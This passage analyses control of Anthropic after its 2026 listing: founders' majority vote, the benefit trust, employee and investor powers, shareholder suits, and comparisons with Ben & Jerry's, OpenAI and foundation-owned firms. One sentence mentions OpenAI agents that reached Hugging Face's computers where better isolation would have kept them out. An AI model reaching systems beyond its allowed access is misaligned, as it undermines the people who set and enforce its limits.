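Giving away shares does not weaken a founder's vote. Each founder has pledged to donate 80% of their Anthropic stock, and Lichtenberg notes that they could give away 98% and still take part in decisions about the controlling share. Four founders who had each given away 98% would together own about 0.1% of Anthropic and could still outvote all the other stockholders. According to Rijo, Amodei also votes the shares of two charities under agreements that the charities cannot revoke.

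Because the founders hold most of the general vote, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. Such companies do not need a majority of independent directors on the board. The trust's four seats could still provide that majority, but only if the trust keeps them filled with independent people.

### How founders and employees can override the trust

The trust's right to elect four directors is separate from the general vote, so the founders cannot take over that right with their 50.1% of the vote alone. But according to Mowshowitz, they can overrule the trust if the employees join them.

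Employees take part in this through Class E stock, which has no financial value and votes only on matters that Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, calls "specified protections". A month before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described the planned stock as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. The override thus appears to need approval from both the founders, through Class F, and the employees, through Class E.

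If the trustees decided that Anthropic's managers were ignoring a serious danger, they might first ask the directors they elected to act, because the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. If those directors refused, the trustees could replace them. The four new directors could then outvote the other three, halt a release and even dismiss the chief executive. The founders could not reverse these decisions through their three seats, so they might ask the employees to help them overrule the trust. The board's decision would stand unless the employees agreed.

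This arrangement is better for the trust than the old failsafe in one respect. In principle, outside investors could once have overruled the trustees by assembling a supermajority. The founders now hold 50.1% of the general vote, so investors cannot assemble even a simple majority without them. An investor who wants faster product launches has to persuade the founders first and then, if the trust resists, the employees too.

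However, employees may be a weak check on the founders. Like the OpenAI staff who sided with Sam Altman in 2023, Anthropic's employees may have money at stake and admire their leaders, who also decide whether to promote them. Rijo adds that employees lose their Class E stock if they join a competitor. This stops rivals from gaining influence through former staff, but it also takes votes away from people who may have left because they disagreed with the founders.

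On the other hand, employees understand the technology, and some joined Anthropic because of its mission. If the founders wanted to abolish the trust for money alone, the staff could refuse. At OpenAI, employees could influence the outcome only by threatening to destroy the company. A formal vote is a calmer way to settle such a dispute, particularly if the trustees can explain their reasons to the staff first.

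The trust could also lose a confrontation with management without a vote. Four directors can dismiss a chief executive, but they cannot make engineers work for a successor, as OpenAI's board discovered. The trustees would need to document their case and find a new chief executive before a confrontation. Mowshowitz doubts that the trust is suited to a dispute over AI safety, and describes it as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Its members in October 2026 were Shah, who runs a global health charity, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, with one seat empty. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put growing pressure on the structure they oversee.

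These four trustees are experienced and have no obvious need for Anthropic's approval. They reportedly earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year in the role but receive no shares. Existing trustees fill vacancies by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board, and they can reappoint one another every year without limit. Unlike Christiano, none of the four is known mainly for research on AI risk, so they depend more on what Anthropic's staff and outside reviewers tell them.

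### Investors with money but no votes

Anthropic's largest outside stockholders have no general vote. Zinner reports that after the listing Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, not counting a final batch of shares sold through the underwriters. At the offer price, the two stakes were worth nearly $400 billion. Amazon's figure is higher than the 12% cap that Rijo reported in October, perhaps because the cap uses a different measure. If either company sells Class N shares to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally become Class A shares, which carry votes. This would spread the 49.9% among more shares without reducing the founders' voting power.

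Some of Anthropic's earliest money came from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that later collapsed. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold a stake of roughly 8% to institutional buyers in 2024 for a reported $884 million, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Founders can choose sympathetic investors but cannot count on them to keep their shares, which is a good argument for putting protections in the charter.

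Non-voting investors can still influence a company through contracts. In November 2026, alongside the public offering, Anthropic sold $26 billion of Class N shares to seven technology companies: Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners. Five of them already supplied it with chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Broadcom had also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to cover the rent on its chips, at 9% interest, rising to 13% during what the contract calls a breach period.

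Google's money is the most relevant to safety decisions because it can depend on revenue. According to Rijo, Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, and Anthropic redacted those targets from the published contract. Zinner reports that $10 billion was still available after the listing. If Anthropic postponed a profitable model for six months, it might miss a target and lose access to some of that money. Google could therefore make the delay expensive without having a vote, but outsiders cannot estimate the expense without knowing the targets. Nothing published shows that a supplier has used its contract to press Anthropic over safety.

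The listing made Anthropic less dependent on any single backer. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the public and private sales, on top of the $131 billion that Mowshowitz calculated it already had. The $10 billion from Google is small by comparison. But Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing, with about $70.7 billion due within a year of 30 September 2026. The two sums together would cover just over a quarter of the total commitment, so Anthropic needs its revenue to keep growing regardless of what its stockholders think.

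Anthropic has spread its purchases among several suppliers, which makes it harder for any one of them to gain the influence that Microsoft had over OpenAI in 2023.

### Suing over the mission after the listing

Stockholders who cannot win a vote can still sue over how Anthropic balances profit and public benefit. The listing made this cheaper by lowering Delaware's threshold for suing from 2% of the shares to $2 million worth. At the offer price of $83, a 2% stake would have cost about $28 billion, whereas $2 million bought about 24,100 shares. At the 20 November closing price of $88.91, the threshold was about 22,500 shares. Plaintiffs can combine their holdings, so 241 people with 100 shares each could have met it at the offer price, for about $8,300 per person. This is the closest members of the public have come to a right to sue Anthropic over its mission, although they would have to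 buy shares and sue as stockholders.

The threshold for suing is based on ownership rather than votes, so Amazon and Google could have met it before the listing and can meet it now. The trust could not meet it with its single share. If the directors neglected the mission, the trustees would have to replace them or persuade other stockholders to sue.

Delaware law lets Anthropic's charter require stockholders to bring claims about the company's internal affairs in Delaware's courts, but does not let it bar them from those courts altogether. The greater obstacle for plaintiffs is the PBC statute's lenient test for directors' decisions. The threat of a lawsuit may still improve the board's records, since directors will want proof that they considered the dangers.

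Easier lawsuits could also make the board less willing to put safety first. An investor who lost money because Anthropic held back a model can assemble the $2 million in stock needed to sue far more easily than a group of worried citizens can. The founders' votes do not protect the directors from such a suit, because shareholder votes do not decide court cases.

### To whom the founders answer

The case for founder control is that it protects a company from the pressure of public markets. An investor who may sell next month has little reason to accept a loss now to reduce a danger that might appear in five years. Anthropic's founders can refuse such investors without fear of losing their seats, and have promised to give away most of their shares. They have also accepted some commercial costs. In 2026 Anthropic lost government business rather than drop its limits on military use, and it held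 back Claude Mythos Preview from general sale.

Founder control is also common, and it has not obviously hurt investors. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter's finding that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have outperformed comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class underperformed by 2.4 points. This doesn't prove that founder control caused the difference, because founders of the companies investors want most can insist on better terms. The comparison also measures returns to stockholders, not benefits to the public. Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half the votes at Meta with less than 15% of its shares, and he can use that control for purposes unrelated to a public mission.

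Investors at Anthropic also cannot remove the founders if they become careless, and only the trust has authority over them on the board. Nor does the founders' share reduce competition from other AI developers. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to speed up its own AI research, and that it will not slow down unless the whole industry does. He also thinks the prospectus plays down the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, the founders have protected themselves from stockholders who might want them to move faster, but they already plan to move very fast.

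An employee who disagrees with the founders can still leave and say why. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*, he warned that AI could cause human extinction and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to AI risk rose sharply. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science research, personally estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he considered the current models low-risk.

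Coxon's resignation informed the public but gave nobody new power over the company. The employees' Class E stock did not yet exist, and it would not have let Coxon vote on how fast Anthropic develops its models, because it covers only limited matters. The trustees could have questioned the founders about Coxon's warning and replaced directors if the answers were poor. Any such discussion would have taken place in private.

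Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first in a promised annual series, gives the trustees one regular opportunity to address the public. The company grades its own progress in five areas it chose, including AI safety and the sharing of AI's benefits, but the report ends with about two pages of commentary from the trust. Trustees who thought the founders were taking too much risk could say so there, long before they needed to replace a director. Delaware does not require a PBC to publish such a report, and OpenAI had apparently not published the one it promised by its first anniversary.

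## Evidence on whether mission guardians change what companies do

Anthropic's trustees and the OpenAI Foundation's directors are mission guardians, meaning that they have power over a company and a duty to protect its mission, even against its investors. The usual worry is that guardians will do too little. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* (Harvard Law Review, 2025) borrows the term "amoral drift" from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who predicted that market pressure and weak legal safeguards would gradually end companies' social missions. On this view, Sam Altman's return in 2023 suggests that OpenAI may already have drifted a long way.

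Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, accept that guardians may do too little but argue that they can also do too much. Investors cannot replace them, and a company cannot reward them for benefiting humanity as it rewards managers for profit, because the goal is too open-ended. Guardians may therefore hurt investors and bring about the opposite of what they intended, a combination Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". They know of only three companies that have combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission conflicted sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They think double trouble has occurred at the first two.

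### Ben & Jerry's, 2000 to 2026

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and ran it for both profit and social good. By 1999 its share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, and in 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever bought it. To get the deal, Unilever agreed to share power with an independent board. Unilever appointed the chief executive, who controlled operations and finances. The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand, and could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably thought would damage the brand. Unilever filled two of the board's eleven seats. The other nine directors elected one another, and only a majority of the nine could remove one of them.

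For two decades the board and Unilever kept their disputes private. The board released flavours in support of progressive causes. According to its later lawsuit, it also persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. If so, the guardians changed a business decision without a public fight, as the founders presumably hoped they would. Fried and Reiter mention the episode but give it little weight, and the evidence comes from one side of a court case.

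The open conflict was about Israel. Avi Zinger had held the licence to make and sell Ben & Jerry's ice cream there since the late 1980s, and he also sold it in territories Israel has occupied since 1967. In 2020 the board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, resolved to end sales in Israeli settlements. Zinger had little choice but to keep selling there, because Israeli law forbids companies to refuse customers based on location. On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, Unilever's appointee, added that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board told NBC that this was not its position.

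At least six US states then ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. Unilever very quickly lost almost $10 billion in market value, although it had also just released disappointing results. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the fall at $20 billion to $26 billion over several months, but more unrelated news could have affected the price over that longer period. The activist investor Nelson Peltz, who had advised Unilever's chief executive to end the boycott, joined the company's board in July 2022. The chief executive announced his retirement that September.

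By then the Ben & Jerry's board had lost the dispute over sales. In June 2022 Unilever settled a lawsuit by Zinger, which let him sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the occupied territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The board sued Unilever and settled that December. Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups, and agreed to buy from Palestinian almond farmers. The parties later set the almond payments at $2 million a year for at least ten years.

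Fried and Reiter regard these payments, at least $25 million in total, as money that the directors extracted for favoured recipients. But the payments also served the directors' cause, so the result was not simply the opposite of what they wanted. It is unclear how much of the money arrived. In 2024 the board sued again, alleging that Unilever had broken the almond promise and wrongly blocked donations. An arbitrator had already found one of Unilever's refusals reasonable.

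In December 2025 Unilever finished spinning off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit directors to nine years, counting years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign a new code of conduct, leaving only the owner's two appointees. Early in 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

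The case also supports a very different lesson. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), an article in the Washington University Law Review, blames the risk posed by an unchecked parent company whose motives differ from its subsidiary's. Magnum's actions fit that reading, because an owner removed directors it supposedly had no power to remove. Fried and Reiter reply that the removals may be unlawful and that for more than four years everyone, including Unilever, acted as if the directors answered to nobody. Fried also discloses that he was an expert witness in a private arbitration related to one of the conflicts the paper describes.

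Fried and Reiter also argue that the boycott fell outside the board's remit, which covered the company's "historical" and "nonpartisan" social mission. If they are right, clearer limits on the guardians' powers might have prevented the dispute without letting investors remove the guardians. Such limits would be much harder to write for OpenAI, because almost anything an AI company does could affect whether AGI benefits humanity.

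### What the argument explains about OpenAI

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in Altman's dismissal. The directors nearly wiped out the investors, and afterwards Altman was still chief executive and most of the directors had gone. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, whom Fried and Reiter describe as among the more safety-minded researchers, later left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter doubt that directors appointed by people with money at stake would have caused such a crisis.

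The investors faced serious danger, but they were not harmed and came out of it very well. The sale of employees' units went ahead, and OpenAI's valuation rose about tenfold by March 2026.

The claim about the mission, that the directors made OpenAI less safe, is weaker because it depends on what they were trying to achieve. They complained mainly about Altman's honesty, and WilmerHale's review found that concern about product safety had not caused the dismissal. Fried and Reiter concede that the directors may have had other motives, perhaps even personal dislike, but say that the damage was the same. That answer holds for the danger to investors but does not establish the claim about safety, which rests largely on the later departures. Murati had worked to bring Altman back, so it would be odd to attribute her departure to the directors' failure to remove him.

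The proposed cause is also uncertain. Altman's dismissal failed because the staff threatened to leave and Microsoft offered them jobs. A board accountable to investors would have faced the same pressure from staff. It might never have voted to dismiss Altman, which would have avoided the crisis but left the directors' complaint unanswered.

Only Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI have had guardians that investors had no agreed way to remove, and two cases are too few to estimate how often guardians cause trouble. The arrangement at Ben & Jerry's lasted 21 years before the public break. Fried and Reiter do not compare these companies with similar ones that had no guardians. Ordinary boards also fall out with owners and mishandle firing chief executives, so some of this trouble might have happened anyway.

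More cases may be slow to appear. Idris's *4% of AI Startups Prioritize Social Interests in Corporate Structure* found only four such companies among 96 US start-ups. Gioino adds that Sutskever and Murati both started new companies without guardians. This evidence fits Fried and Reiter's prediction that few firms will choose guardians, although founders may simply prefer to keep control themselves.

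Fried and Reiter also argue that, even if guardians have excellent judgment, the public gains little when they stop a profitable project that a competitor without guardians can take over. This argument is persuasive for a product that rivals can copy within months, but less so for safety during testing. Better isolation could have kept OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face's computers whatever other developers were doing.

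They do not expect another crisis at OpenAI soon. The directors are new, rivals have caught up, and engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere. But the 2025 restructuring left the Foundation's directors unaccountable to investors, and nobody can predict who their successors will be. In 2000, nobody would have expected a dispute over Israel to break up the arrangement at Ben & Jerry's. Fried told Gioino that if the structure makes it hard for OpenAI to go public at a reasonable valuation, the company might ask the attorneys general to change the 2025 conditions.

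### Can investors still end Anthropic's trust?

Fried and Reiter preferred Anthropic's design because it let a stockholder supermajority of undisclosed size end the trust, a failsafe they called a "kill switch". Investors had another safeguard on the board, because the company might need approval from their director or at least 61% of the board for matters listed in an unpublished agreement. On a board of seven, 61% means five directors, one more than the trust could elect.

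Fried and Reiter did not expect stockholders to use the switch often, because trustees who know that stockholders can dismiss them will usually avoid extreme decisions. They also did not expect stockholders to use it when humanity was really in danger, because most would not want to and the rest would fear public criticism or government intervention. In theory, the switch would therefore restrain only unreasonable trustees.

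This assumes people can agree on who is being unreasonable. Suppose the trustees see a 5% chance that a new model will cause a catastrophe, while investors put it at 0.01%. The trustees would think a delay obviously necessary, and the investors would think it absurd. Neither side could prove its estimate, but only the investors could override the other side. The trustees might give way without anyone outside learning they had objected.

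Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the switch protects investors by making the trustees more likely to do too little. It also makes the trust's record hard to interpret, because trustees who never confront the company may be satisfied with it or afraid of losing their power. Fried and Reiter say they do not know why Anthropic has avoided a crisis, but they are confident that the switch makes one much less likely. They base that confidence on reasoning about incentives, since no dispute has tested the switch.

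The paper was published in May 2026, and Anthropic's stock-market listing that November made this part of it out of date. The paper had noted that the founders' shares might help them stop other investors from overriding the trust, and presumed that a listing would weaken this power by diluting the founders' stakes. Instead, because of the founders' special share, outside investors can apparently no longer override the trust on their own. Gioino's headline about a mission "Wall Street can veto" was accurate in June but out of date by the time the shares began trading.

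Fried and Reiter define guardians as "fully insulated" when investors have no way to disarm them. Anthropic's trustees now fit that definition, at least with respect to outside investors. They still differ from the OpenAI Foundation in that they may consider profit and have fewer vetoes. But investors have lost the power to disarm the trustees, which Fried and Reiter considered the most important difference.

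The trustees still have reason to be careful, because the founders and employees could together overrule them. The founders would lose money if the trustees ruined the company, and they also have reputations to protect and strong opinions about AI. The change protects the trust from impatient investors, but it gives the founders a say in removing the only people on the board's side of the company who can check them.

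### Companies that foundations control

Other companies also have guardians that investors cannot remove. In Denmark, foundations control many successful listed companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints a majority of the company's directors. In the United States, a charitable trust that supports a school holds roughly 80% of the votes in the chocolate maker Hershey.

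Fried and Reiter exclude companies such as Hershey and Novo Nordisk because their guardians benefit when the business makes money. Hershey's trustees need its profits to pay for the Milton Hershey School. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has to provide a stable basis for the company's commercial and research activities, and it needs a steady flow of cash to fund medical research and humanitarian work.

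| Company | Guardians | What they must pursue | Can outside investors remove them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's, 2000 to 2025 | Nine directors who elected one another | A social mission and the brand's integrity | No, but a new owner forced them out |
| OpenAI | The nonprofit's directors | AGI that benefits all of humanity | No |
| Anthropic before the listing | Trustees who elect most directors | A balance of public benefit, profit and other interests | Yes, by an undisclosed supermajority |
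| Anthropic since the listing | Trustees who elect most directors | The same balance | Not without the founders |
| Hershey | Trustees of a charitable trust | Income for a school | No |
| Novo Nordisk | A foundation's directors | A stable business, research and charity | No |

Fried and Reiter cite studies that look mainly at financial results. They quote Eldar and Ørberg's 2026 finding that Novo Nordisk maximises the value of its cash flows much as its competitors do. Klick and Sitkoff's 2008 study of Hershey, however, found that the trust's control had costs, because the people running the trust did not always act in the interest of its beneficiaries or other stockholders.

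Novo Nordisk's record is evidence against the broad claim that investors suffer whenever they cannot remove a company's controllers. But it provides little evidence about whether guardians would give up profit to protect the public, because the Novo Nordisk Foundation rarely has to make that choice. A foundation that runs a company much as ordinary owners would may be a good owner without being a strong guardian of anything but the company.

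The need for capital further weakens the comparison. Hershey and Novo Nordisk pay cash out to the bodies that control them, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly had to raise money from investors. An investor who dislikes Novo Nordisk's foundation can sell their shares without depriving the company of money, but one who refuses to join OpenAI's next funding round can slow its work. Guardians may therefore have to worry about what investors will think even when they are safe from dismissal.

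Other foundation-controlled companies avoid this problem by having no outside investors. At the German engineering group Bosch, a charitable foundation holds about 94% of the equity but doesn't have control, and a separate trust has 93% of the votes. At the clothing company Patagonia, a trust holds all the voting shares and a nonprofit holds the rest. Both companies separate money from control, as Anthropic does, but neither is evidence that the separation would last if a company had to raise hundreds of billions of dollars.

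OpenAI resembles Hershey and Novo Nordisk in that its Foundation owns a large part of the company, so higher profits give the Foundation's directors more to spend on charity. Fried and Reiter think this may make the directors less willing to sacrifice revenue. A financial stake therefore lowers the risk of a destructive conflict with investors, but it also makes the directors less independent of the business they are supposed to restrain.

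### Comparing Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Lévesque compares the legal forms of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic with their conduct. OpenAI has had three successive forms, so one can also compare its conduct under each. She concludes that the three companies converge on commercial goals despite their different structures.

She attributes this to the cost of AI. Developers have to keep raising money to train and run their models, even when they are growing rapidly. Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 but made an operating loss of $1.26 billion.

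Three companies are too few to isolate the effect of legal form, because so much else differs between them. Anthropic's founders chose a trust partly because they already worried about the dangers of AI. If Anthropic behaves cautiously, those worries might explain both the trust and the caution. Timing is another difference. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, years before chatbots became a large business, while Anthropic began in 2021 and soon had to compete with ChatGPT.

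Following OpenAI over time avoids some of these problems, since Altman and Greg Brockman have been there throughout. But OpenAI set up the capped-profit company because it wanted more capital, and removed the caps when investors demanded it, so financial pressure could have caused both the new structure and the more commercial conduct that followed. Competition also grew over the same years, and the models became far more valuable.

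A comparison of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also leaves out any developer that turned away investors whenever they threatened its mission, because such a company would probably never have become one of the leaders. If such companies exist, leaving them out makes the commercial outcome look more inevitable than it may be.

It is also hard to decide what counts as putting money first. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly". Anthropic's decision in 2026 to keep Claude Mythos Preview off general sale looks costly, as does OpenAI's decision that year to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. A sceptic can find a commercial motive for each, such as publicity or avoiding complaints about a bad product. But if any possible commercial motive is enough, no decision could count against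 the claim that companies always put money first. A fair test would specify in advance how much revenue a company must give up, and for what reason.

*Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026), a summary published two weeks before the full report, makes the narrower claim that "corporate structure alone does not force" AI companies to pursue their public missions. The evidence supports this much better than the conclusion that all three companies settle every conflict in favour of money. A few failures are enough to show that a legal form offers no guarantee, but the broader conclusion requires examining the conflicts in which the companies might have done otherwise.

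The defence department's negotiations with Anthropic and OpenAI in February 2026 offer a closer comparison, because both companies were dealing with the same customer in the same month. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, while OpenAI signed an agreement. OpenAI had the stricter rule on paper, since its directors must ignore stockholders' financial interests in safety and security decisions, while Anthropic's directors may balance those interests against the mission. If legal form had determined how the companies responded, OpenAI should have been at least as reluctant as Anthropic. The founders' convictions may explain more, but the companies may also have received different terms, and there is no public record of OpenAI's guardians reviewing the agreement.

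Since structure alone is not enough, Lévesque looks for ways that outsiders can hold companies to their promises. She expects stock-market listings to weaken the incentive to put mission above profit, but also to allow shareholder activism and claims under securities law. At Anthropic, activists can publicise a problem but cannot outvote the founders. Securities law lets investors sue if a company misleads them about something important, such as how it tests its models. It does not require the company to make safe choices, so a company could comply by accurately warning investors that profit may sometimes come first.

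In an early test of such a claim, investors sued Unilever and some of its officers over the Ben & Jerry's dispute, alleging that they had misrepresented the risks of the Israel boycott and the conflict with the independent board. The court dismissed the case because the investors had not shown the required intent to deceive.
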